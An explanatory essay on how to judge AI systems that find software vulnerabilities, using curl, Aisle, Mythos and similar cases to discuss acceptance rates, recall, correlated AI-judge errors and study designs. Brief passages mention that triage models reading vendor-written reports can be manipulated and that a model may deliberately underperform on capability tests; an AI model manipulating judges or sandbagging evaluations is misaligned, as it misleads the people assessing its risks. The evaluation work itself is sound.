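In a 2026 pilot, GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 private reports for six open-source projects, according to Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the steps. A Microsoft model called MAI Cyber scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that the problems were real and worked out fixes, spending about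 two days on each project.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached a released version. Maintainers had therefore accepted at least 56% of the reports as real bugs. The share could be much higher, because some of the other 44 may have been waiting for a fix, but 商傳媒 doesn't give the number of rejections.

"Thousands" means at least 2,000, so the reports are at most about 5% of the raw findings. Some of the others were duplicates, and many were presumably false. Without knowing how many were real, an evaluator can't calculate recall even among the model's own findings.

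The filter suits the pilot's purpose of saving maintainers time. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix. At that rate, 99 reports take 50 to 100 hours to read, and 2,000 would take at least 1,000 hours.

Recall for the whole program is even lower if the system never detected some of the vulnerabilities. If the program in the invented example has another 300 vulnerabilities that nobody knows about, the 90 true reports cover 18% of the total rather than 45%.

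Like OpenAI with Aardvark, Microsoft has therefore measured recall on known flaws. It reported that its MDASH scanning system found 96% of past vulnerabilities in clfs.sys, a Windows component that handles logs, and 100% of those in tcpip.sys, which handles network traffic, according to InfoQ (2026). But people had already found these vulnerabilities, and the flaws they have missed for years may be harder for AI systems to find too.

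Ecologists estimate the number of animals in a forest by catching some, marking them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. An evaluator could do something similar with two AI systems. If one finds 60 vulnerabilities, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100, and the first system's estimated recall is 60%. But this assumes that a vulnerability found by one system is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If the program also has 200 vulnerabilities that neither system can find, the estimated total is still 100, but the first system's real recall is 20%. The method would overestimate the recall of AI systems that tend to miss the same vulnerabilities.

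### When AI helps to judge AI

Shared mistakes are also a problem if the judge uses AI. Only a small share of maintainers' replies involve AI so far, but it is growing quickly. After the rise in low-quality reports, HackerOne advised customers to use AI-assisted triage tools with human oversight, according to Help Net Security. Several people at the CVE Program's forum in July 2026 implied that "AI to assess AI reports" was becoming inevitable.

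How much this threatens independence depends on what the AI does. Looking up whether a function exists, as Ayala's MINT does, or running a reproducer and recording the crash doesn't depend on a language model's opinion, so these checks are unlikely to repeat the finder's mistake. The risk is greater when a model judges an argument about how an attacker might reach some code.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Choosing a judge from another company therefore only partly solves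 the problem.

Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, *n* is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

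Correlated errors can also create false differences between systems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ignoring correlated errors made one system appear significantly better in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper analysis showed no significant difference.

These studies didn't use vulnerability reports, and a judge that can run code has better evidence than one that can only read. But the finder and the judge could easily misunderstand a project's threat model in the same way, since they can't check their understanding of it by running a program.

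Shared errors can make the Rogan–Gladen correction worse than no correction. Suppose an AI-assisted triage team rejects 95% of false reports written by people, but only 70% of false reports from a model related to its own. It accepts 90% of true reports from either source. If half of the AI system's reports are true, the acceptance rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. An evaluator who measured specificity on the human reports would adjust this to 0.55 / 0.85 ≈ 65%, which is further from the true value of 50%.

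The formula works even if the judge and the finder aren't independent, as long as *s* and *c* are correct for this finder's reports. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each model it grades.

AI triage has other weaknesses. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the CVE Program's forum that models can misclassify findings, fail without clear warning, or be manipulated. Manipulation is a particular concern here because the company that wants a good score also writes the text that the triage model reads.

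### Study designs that reduce the error

**Re-grading a sample** is probably the most useful remedy for its cost. Suppose maintainers accept 220 of 400 reports and reject 180. The evaluator pays experts to examine 40 randomly chosen reports from each group thoroughly, and they conclude that 38 of the accepted reports and 8 of the rejected ones are true. Applying these rates to all 400 reports gives 209 true reports among the accepted ones and 36 among the rejected ones. The estimated precision is therefore 245 / 400 = 61%, compared with an acceptance rate of 55%.

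Because the sample comes from this system's own reports, the evaluator doesn't have to assume that maintainers treat all systems alike. A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction, has the same advantage. It starts with the share of true findings in a trusted sample, then adjusts it:

estimate = *y* + *λ*(*q* − *q*′).

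Here *y* is the share of true findings in the sample, *q* is the acceptance rate for all reports, and *q*′ is the acceptance rate within the sample. The evaluator chooses the weight *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. The second term corrects the estimate if the sample happens to contain too many reports that maintainers accepted.

This method needs a new sample for every new system. At curl's estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours per report, carefully examining 80 reports would take 120 to 960 hours. The experts can also be wrong, particularly if they know the project less well than its maintainers do.

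**A second judge** can show how consistent the verdicts are. This judge shouldn't know which system wrote a report or what the first judge decided. Agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. If two judges each wrongly accept 5% of false reports and their errors are independent, they will both accept only 0.25% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, like those of the nine AI judges, they will both accept about 2.1%. A human who works from the code and the project's policy is therefore a better second judge than another AI when the first judge is an AI. Grading everything twice doubles the work, and a small project may not have a second qualified person.

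**Mixing AI and human reports** in one queue lets maintainers judge both by the same standard. The evaluator can also test whether maintainers are harsher when they know that AI wrote a report, by disclosing the source of some reports and hiding it for others. To hide the source, someone has to rewrite all the reports in the same format, since AI-written text is often recognisable. Mixing the reports doesn't correct for differences in how hard the findings are to judge. If people mostly report easy flaws, they could get a higher acceptance rate than an equally precise AI system that reports harder ones.

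**Planting known cases** gives the most direct measurement of *s* and *c*. With the project's consent, an evaluator adds some reports known to be true and some known to be false, then counts the maintainers' mistakes. The true reports could describe flaws inserted into a private copy of the program, where they can't endanger users. Consent matters because false reports use up time that maintainers are short of. At curl's rate, 50 false reports would take a team 75 to 600 hours. Maintainers who know that some reports are fake may also check more carefully than usual. If the planted flaws are easier to recognise than the AI system's real findings, the measured *s* will be too high, so the planted flaws should vary in difficulty.

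**Registering findings beforehand** makes it harder for a company to hide its failures. Anthropic does a version of this in its public ledger, where it publishes a hash for each finding, a code computed from the finding's details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but changing even one word of them would produce a different hash. When the company later publishes the details, outsiders can check that they match. Withdrawn entries stay in the ledger with a label, so the company can't quietly delete them.

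The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. It covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so more than 30,000 of Anthropic's 37,966 candidates have no entry, and the ledger can't show how many real flaws the filter discarded. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the date a hash first appeared. A stronger version would register every candidate with an outside party before anyone checks it. The hashes take almost no effort to compute, but the company would have to keep a record of every discarded candidate and eventually let someone examine them.

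**Reporting every outcome category** is the easiest remedy, but the categories have to be clear. The security firm Trail of Bits publishes a running count for its bug-finding initiative, which covers 70 codebases. It lists 2,036 potential bugs, of which 1,357 are "reported + confirmed", 213 have a proposed fix and 466 have a fix that the project has merged. The total includes reports closed during triage, and the three categories account for all of it, so the closed reports must be counted among them, most likely in the first. Outsiders can see that projects have merged fixes for 23% of the potential bugs, but not how many they rejected. Separate counts for confirmed vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs, rejections, duplicates and undecided reports would show this, and the firm presumably has the records to produce them.

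## What an accepted report shows about an AI system's abilities

An accepted report is good evidence that the flaw it describes exists and was previously unknown. Companies also cite accepted reports as evidence that attackers could use the flaw, that the AI found it without expert help, or that one system is more capable or dangerous than another. Those claims usually depend on things the verdict doesn't record, such as how long the system searched or what people did with its output.

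### Whether the flaw exists and was new

In June 2026, curl's maintainers published CVE-2026-8932, a flaw that the security company Aisle had reported. libcurl could keep using an open connection after a program changed the certificate that identified it to the server, so the program might continue under its old identity. Aisle (2026) dates the flaw to a release of 22 March 2001, which makes it the oldest reported vulnerability in curl. The maintainers confirmed and fixed it, so there is little reason to doubt it was real.

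The flaw's age is good evidence that the AI system didn't remember the answer from its training data. But "unknown" only means that nobody had told the project about the flaw, and an attacker who found it would have good reason to keep quiet.

A flaw can also be new and still closely resemble an old one. Suppose Larkspur, the fictional image library, publishes an advisory about its missing check on the number of colours. An AI system reads the advisory, looks for the same mistake elsewhere, and finds it in the code for animated images. The second flaw is real and new, but the system learned what to look for from the advisory.

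Stenberg says that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, many researchers use AI to search for similar mistakes. A scan of curl with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in May 2026 included a search for variants of curl's past CVEs. Stenberg wrote at the time that AI tools had found many new instances of familiar errors, but no new kind of vulnerability.

Being first to find a flaw doesn't show that only one system could have found it, either. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg suggests that other people would probably have found the 45 flaws in the November batch if the project hadn't asked for the scan. Since 26 October, curl's LOW and MEDIUM reports have also been public before the fix is released, so an AI agent with web access could get a "new" finding by reading one. An evaluator should check what the agent could access on the day it searched.

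### Whether an attacker could use it

On 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in how curl uploads files. In the right conditions, a malicious server that received an upload could run its own code on the sender's computer. Tong had found the flaw with OSS Scanner several weeks before curl enrolled in the service. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours, rated it HIGH and gave it the number CVE-2026-92392.

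Stenberg (2026) explains in *A UAF turned RCE* that the flaw is a "use-after-free". A program sets aside memory for a task and frees it afterwards so that other data can be stored there. If the program later uses the old address, it may treat the new data as the old data. In curl's case, the new data could come from the malicious server. The old data had included the location of code for curl to run, so a server that replaced it could direct curl to the attacker's code. Operating systems randomise memory locations to make this difficult, but the flaw also gave the server information about those locations.

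A crash was still the more likely outcome. For an attack to succeed, the server's data had to land in exactly the right place, and memory layout differs between Linux distributions, library versions and applications. The attacker also had to know the victim's processor type and had room for only about 23 bytes. If any of this went wrong, curl would probably try to use a meaningless address and crash. The victim also had to upload a file of roughly the right size to a server with a valid certificate. The maintainers considered a successful attack so unlikely that they rated the severity HIGH rather than CRITICAL.

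Tong's report included a packaged test environment for reproducing the code execution. This is much stronger evidence than a crash, because it shows that an attacker could take control in at least one realistic setup. The attack might still not work reliably against strangers' computers. Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email of 16 October that a successful attack would take "a long series of bad luck".

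According to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026), no source had reported attacks using the flaw. That is normal even for serious vulnerabilities. Past estimates have usually put the share of published vulnerabilities known to have been exploited below 10%. The true share must be higher, since some attacks go unnoticed, and it could rise if AI makes exploits easier to write. Even so, criminals are very unlikely to want to exploit every vulnerability in a list of 100 CVEs.

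### Why one finding can outweigh dozens

The October release of curl fixed 24 CVEs, of which only CVE-2026-92392 was rated above LOW. Because of it, the maintainers released the new version after six weeks instead of the usual eight. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) noted that curl had published only two other HIGH vulnerabilities since 2021.

The difference is partly in who was exposed. libcurl uses HTTP/2, the protocol involved, by default for secure web addresses if the server supports it, so many ordinary uploads could reach the faulty code. CVE-2026-10536, another use-after-free, which Aisle reported and curl fixed in June, affects a program only if its developer has used an option for ranking HTTP/2 transfers. curl's *HTTP/2 stream-dependency tree UAF* (2026) calls this option "extremely rarely used". The program must then also reset and close the transfer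 in a particular order. Twenty flaws like this could be less useful to an attacker than one that affects default settings.

Standard severity scores don't reliably capture the difference. Intruder, a security company that tracks CVEs, lists a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10 (CRITICAL) for CVE-2026-10536, but curl's maintainers rated it below HIGH. An evaluator who used CVSS scores to count critical findings would treat this flaw as one of the most dangerous an AI system could find.

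An evaluator can avoid this by recording what an attack requires and what the reporter demonstrated. For Larkspur's colour-count flaw, the evaluator would write "crashes when someone opens a malicious file, no code execution shown". Writing this takes longer than copying a severity label, but the evaluator needs these details to judge whether the AI system is dangerous.

### How much of the work the AI did

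Maintainers see a finished report, so they often can't tell how much of it is the AI's work. Stenberg wrote that Tong's discovery "presumably" involved Anthropic's models. curl's record for another flaw lists "Luna with Claude" and "Anthropic" as the finders but doesn't show who did what.

Aisle's work on curl is the hardest case because the results are so good. Aisle has found 35 CVEs in curl, more than any other group or person. Five came in 2025, six in June 2026, six in early September and 18 in October. Aisle says it has also found 160 other valid bugs.

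Fort (2026), who works for Aisle, describes its AI system as autonomous in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) describes its findings as "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Both descriptions could be accurate if the AI finds possible flaws by itself and engineers then check them, discard the weak ones and discuss the rest with curl's maintainers. But "autonomous" would be misleading if engineers also chose which code to search or noticed the important part of an unclear result. Curl's record of one of these findings doesn't show how the work was divided. It just names Fort as the finder.

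To credit the model, a company would have to disclose at least the following:

- **The model and the harness.** The harness is the software around the model, which decides what code it reads, which tools it can run and when it tries again. Aisle attributes its results to a system of several agents rather than to any one model.
- **The information supplied.** A list of past vulnerabilities or a hint about a suspicious file can make the search much easier.
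- **The compute.** This includes the number of attempts and what they cost, counting the ones that found nothing.
- **The human work.** Outsiders need to know who chose the targets, how many candidates people discarded, and whether they corrected or extended the AI's findings before submission.

Compute matters because a rare success becomes likely with enough attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw each time it searches a program. If the attempts are independent, it has an 18% chance of finding the flaw at least once in 20 attempts, and over 99% in 500. A company that can pay for 500 attempts could therefore announce a discovery that a researcher with the same model, but only enough money for 20, would probably miss.

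The most convincing evidence would come from changing one part at a time. An evaluator could run the same harness with a weaker model, then run the original model with a simple harness, using the same code and budget. If the weaker model finds nearly as much, the harness accounts for most of the result. With the maintainers' agreement, the evaluator could also submit a random sample of raw findings without human checking, to see how much that checking had contributed.

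A company choosing a security auditor can reasonably judge Aisle by the 35 vulnerabilities, whoever found them, but a government worried about what an amateur could do with the same AI needs to know how much the engineers contributed.

### What the Mythos scan of curl can show

Anthropic had presented Mythos as unusually good at finding security flaws, and at first gave only selected organisations access. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl, but the access was delayed, so someone who already had it used Mythos to scan about 178,000 lines of curl's code for him.

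The results arrived on 6 May, and curl's maintainers confirmed only one of the five claimed vulnerabilities. The scan also listed about twenty findings as ordinary bugs, and barely any were false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing" and said he saw no evidence that it was much better than earlier tools, though he added that it might be better on other code.

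His conclusion reasonably describes what curl gained from the scan, but it is weak evidence about Mythos's abilities. Aisle, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already searched the same code, and their work had led to hundreds of fixes. Those earlier tools had more flaws to find, and easier ones, than Mythos did.

Suppose a program has 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. A weaker AI system finds 50 of the easy ones, and the maintainers fix them. A stronger system, which can find every easy flaw and half the hard ones, then searches the fixed program. It finds the remaining 10 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. The published totals are 50 for the weaker system and 30 for the stronger, although the stronger one would have found 80 if it had gone first.

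The same model can have very different results elsewhere. Mozilla's staff found 271 security bugs in Firefox with a version of Mythos that spring. Experts had also examined Firefox heavily, so earlier auditing can't fully explain the difference. Firefox is a much larger program, and Mozilla's staff could direct the search themselves. Aisle's results also vary by project. Aisle lists 261 CVEs in 67 projects, 115 of them high or critical, while curl's maintainers rated none of its findings in curl that highly. Some of this difference comes from the rating systems, but an evaluator who knew only Aisle's results in curl would probably underestimate it.

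### Six to zero

Aisle argues that results on curl show its system is better than those of the largest AI companies. Aisle had six of the 18 CVEs in the June release. By its count, the next AI security company had three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had one each. The remaining seven came from other people, who may also have used those models. The totals also don't show how long anyone searched.

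The events of August are better evidence. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find anything more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. Aisle then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Within days, curl's maintainers had assigned CVE numbers to six of them, all rated LOW. According to Aisle, only one of the 29 was a false positive, and the rest were minor bugs.

Here Aisle was at a disadvantage because the other tools had searched first. Stenberg had also published their empty results before Aisle started, so nobody could adjust them afterwards. It is fair to conclude that Aisle's system and staff could find real flaws that the other tools, as curl's maintainers had used them, did not.

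Fort goes further and gives the score as "six to zero". But Mythos's zero covers only what it could still find after the maintainers had dealt with its earlier findings, and the same may be true of the empty Codex list. Aisle's staff also had months of experience with curl, and nobody has published the compute or human time that each side used. Selection is also a problem, because a company that sells a vulnerability finder is much less likely to write about a search that found nothing.

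A fair comparison would give both systems the same unmodified version of a program, the same budget and the same amount of human help. The evaluator would repeat this on many programs, since one system might happen to suit a particular program better.

Even then, the more capable system wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous. Danger also depends on whether the system can turn flaws into working attacks, how much skill its user needs, and who has access. A system that only its maker can run, and whose findings go straight to maintainers, could do less harm than systems that find fewer vulnerabilities.

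### When companies cite these verdicts

Outside verdicts also appear in the publications that AI companies use to describe their systems. The examples below differ in what they can support.

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cited ten CVEs for Aardvark, and later fourteen for Codex Security | The tool and OpenAI's staff found at least that many publishable flaws | How many reports failed, and how serious the flaws were |
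| Aardvark identified 92% of known and inserted flaws | High recall on those tests | Recall on flaws that people have missed |
| All 112 bugs that Anthropic sent to Mozilla were real | The submitted reports were accurate | How many candidates Anthropic discarded |
| Contractors gave the same severity as Claude Mythos Preview in 89% of sampled reports | The model's ratings resembled those of experts whom Anthropic hired | Whether maintainers would agree |
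| FFmpeg's maintainers treated a bug found by Google's Big Sleep as real | The flaw existed | Whether it would ever matter to users |

All of this evidence has some value, but a reader could easily overestimate what it shows. A total of ten CVEs doesn't by itself measure a system's skill, because the system could have run ten searches or ten thousand to find them.

The problem is more serious in a system card, the document in which a company describes a model's abilities and risks. A CVE cited there can support a warning that the model can find real flaws, but not a reassurance that it can't do something worse.

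### A floor under ability, but no ceiling

A confirmed finding sets a lower bound on a system's ability. Tong's report showed that Anthropic's scanner and staff could find a serious flaw in well-audited software, and later failures would not change that. The bound applies to the scanner and staff together, so the model by itself may be less capable.

A lack of confirmed findings doesn't set a ceiling in the same way, and curl is an unusually clear example. According to The Hacker News, CVE-2026-92392 had been in every curl release since February 2025. It must therefore have been there in May, when the Mythos scan reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. The bug is a use-after-free, which is a memory-safety vulnerability, and it involves HTTP/2, which the scan had covered. It was still there on 24 August, when Mythos could find nothing more. Aisle's six CVEs from that week didn't include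 it either, and Tong reported it three weeks later.

Anthropic hasn't said which model OSS Scanner uses. If it was Mythos, the same model found a serious flaw once someone searched differently or for longer. If it was a newer model, the August result was out of date within weeks. Either way, anyone who concluded from that result that Anthropic's AI couldn't find serious flaws in curl would have been wrong.

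Rejected reports don't show the upper limit of a model's ability either, since many of them describe real faults. A model could have a hundred reports rejected and still be able to find a flaw like Tong's, and one such flaw may be enough for an attacker.

But a claim that a system is safe to release often needs a ceiling. The company has to show that the model probably can't do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting serious flaws for a user with little skill. To do that, an evaluator needs a set of flaws that the model could have found, so that failures count. Suppose an evaluator inserts 60 serious flaws into private copies of programs and the model finds none. If its true chance of finding each one were *r*, the probability of missing all 60 would be

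(1 − *r*)^60.

This falls to 5% when *r* is about 4.9%. The evaluator could therefore say with 95% confidence that the model finds fewer than one in twenty such flaws. An empty report on a live project gives no comparable limit, because nobody knows how many flaws the project had.

Even this ceiling applies only to flaws like the inserted ones, and only to the harness and compute that the evaluator used. Somebody else might soon build a better harness, so the evaluator should give the model good tools and ample compute, and check that it isn't deliberately performing below its ability. A developer that wants a reassuring result has an incentive to skip these steps.

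### Why outside verdicts are still worth having

The weaknesses of outside verdicts don't make a developer's own tests more trustworthy. Fort, who has an interest in the argument, correctly points out that a benchmark's answers may already be in a model's training data, and that curl's maintainers, not Aisle, decided which of Aisle's findings were real and deserved a CVE.

curl's experience also shows how unreliable self-grading can be. The Mythos scan in May and the OSS Scanner batch in November together labelled 50 findings as vulnerabilities, and the maintainers confirmed six. Part of the gap comes from curl's strict standard. But without the maintainers' verdicts, the published total could easily have been 50.

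A developer's tests have advantages that live projects lack, such as a known number of flaws, equal budgets and repeated attempts. It may be possible to combine these with the advantages of live projects. On 7 October, curl had 22 confirmed vulnerabilities that it hadn't yet published, and the total reached 24 by the release a week later. While such flaws are unpublished, an evaluator could give several AI systems the same public source code and the same budget, then ask the maintainers to count how many of the flaws each system found. The systems couldn't have learned the answers from published advisories, and the developers wouldn't grade themselves. A system that found none of the 24 would probably detect less than about 12% of flaws of that kind.

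The test would favour systems that resemble the ones that found the flaws, and Aisle had found 18 of the 24. The maintainers would also have to do the scoring just before a release, when they are busiest. curl now handles most of its vulnerabilities in public, so an evaluator would need a project that still keeps them private until the fix is ready.
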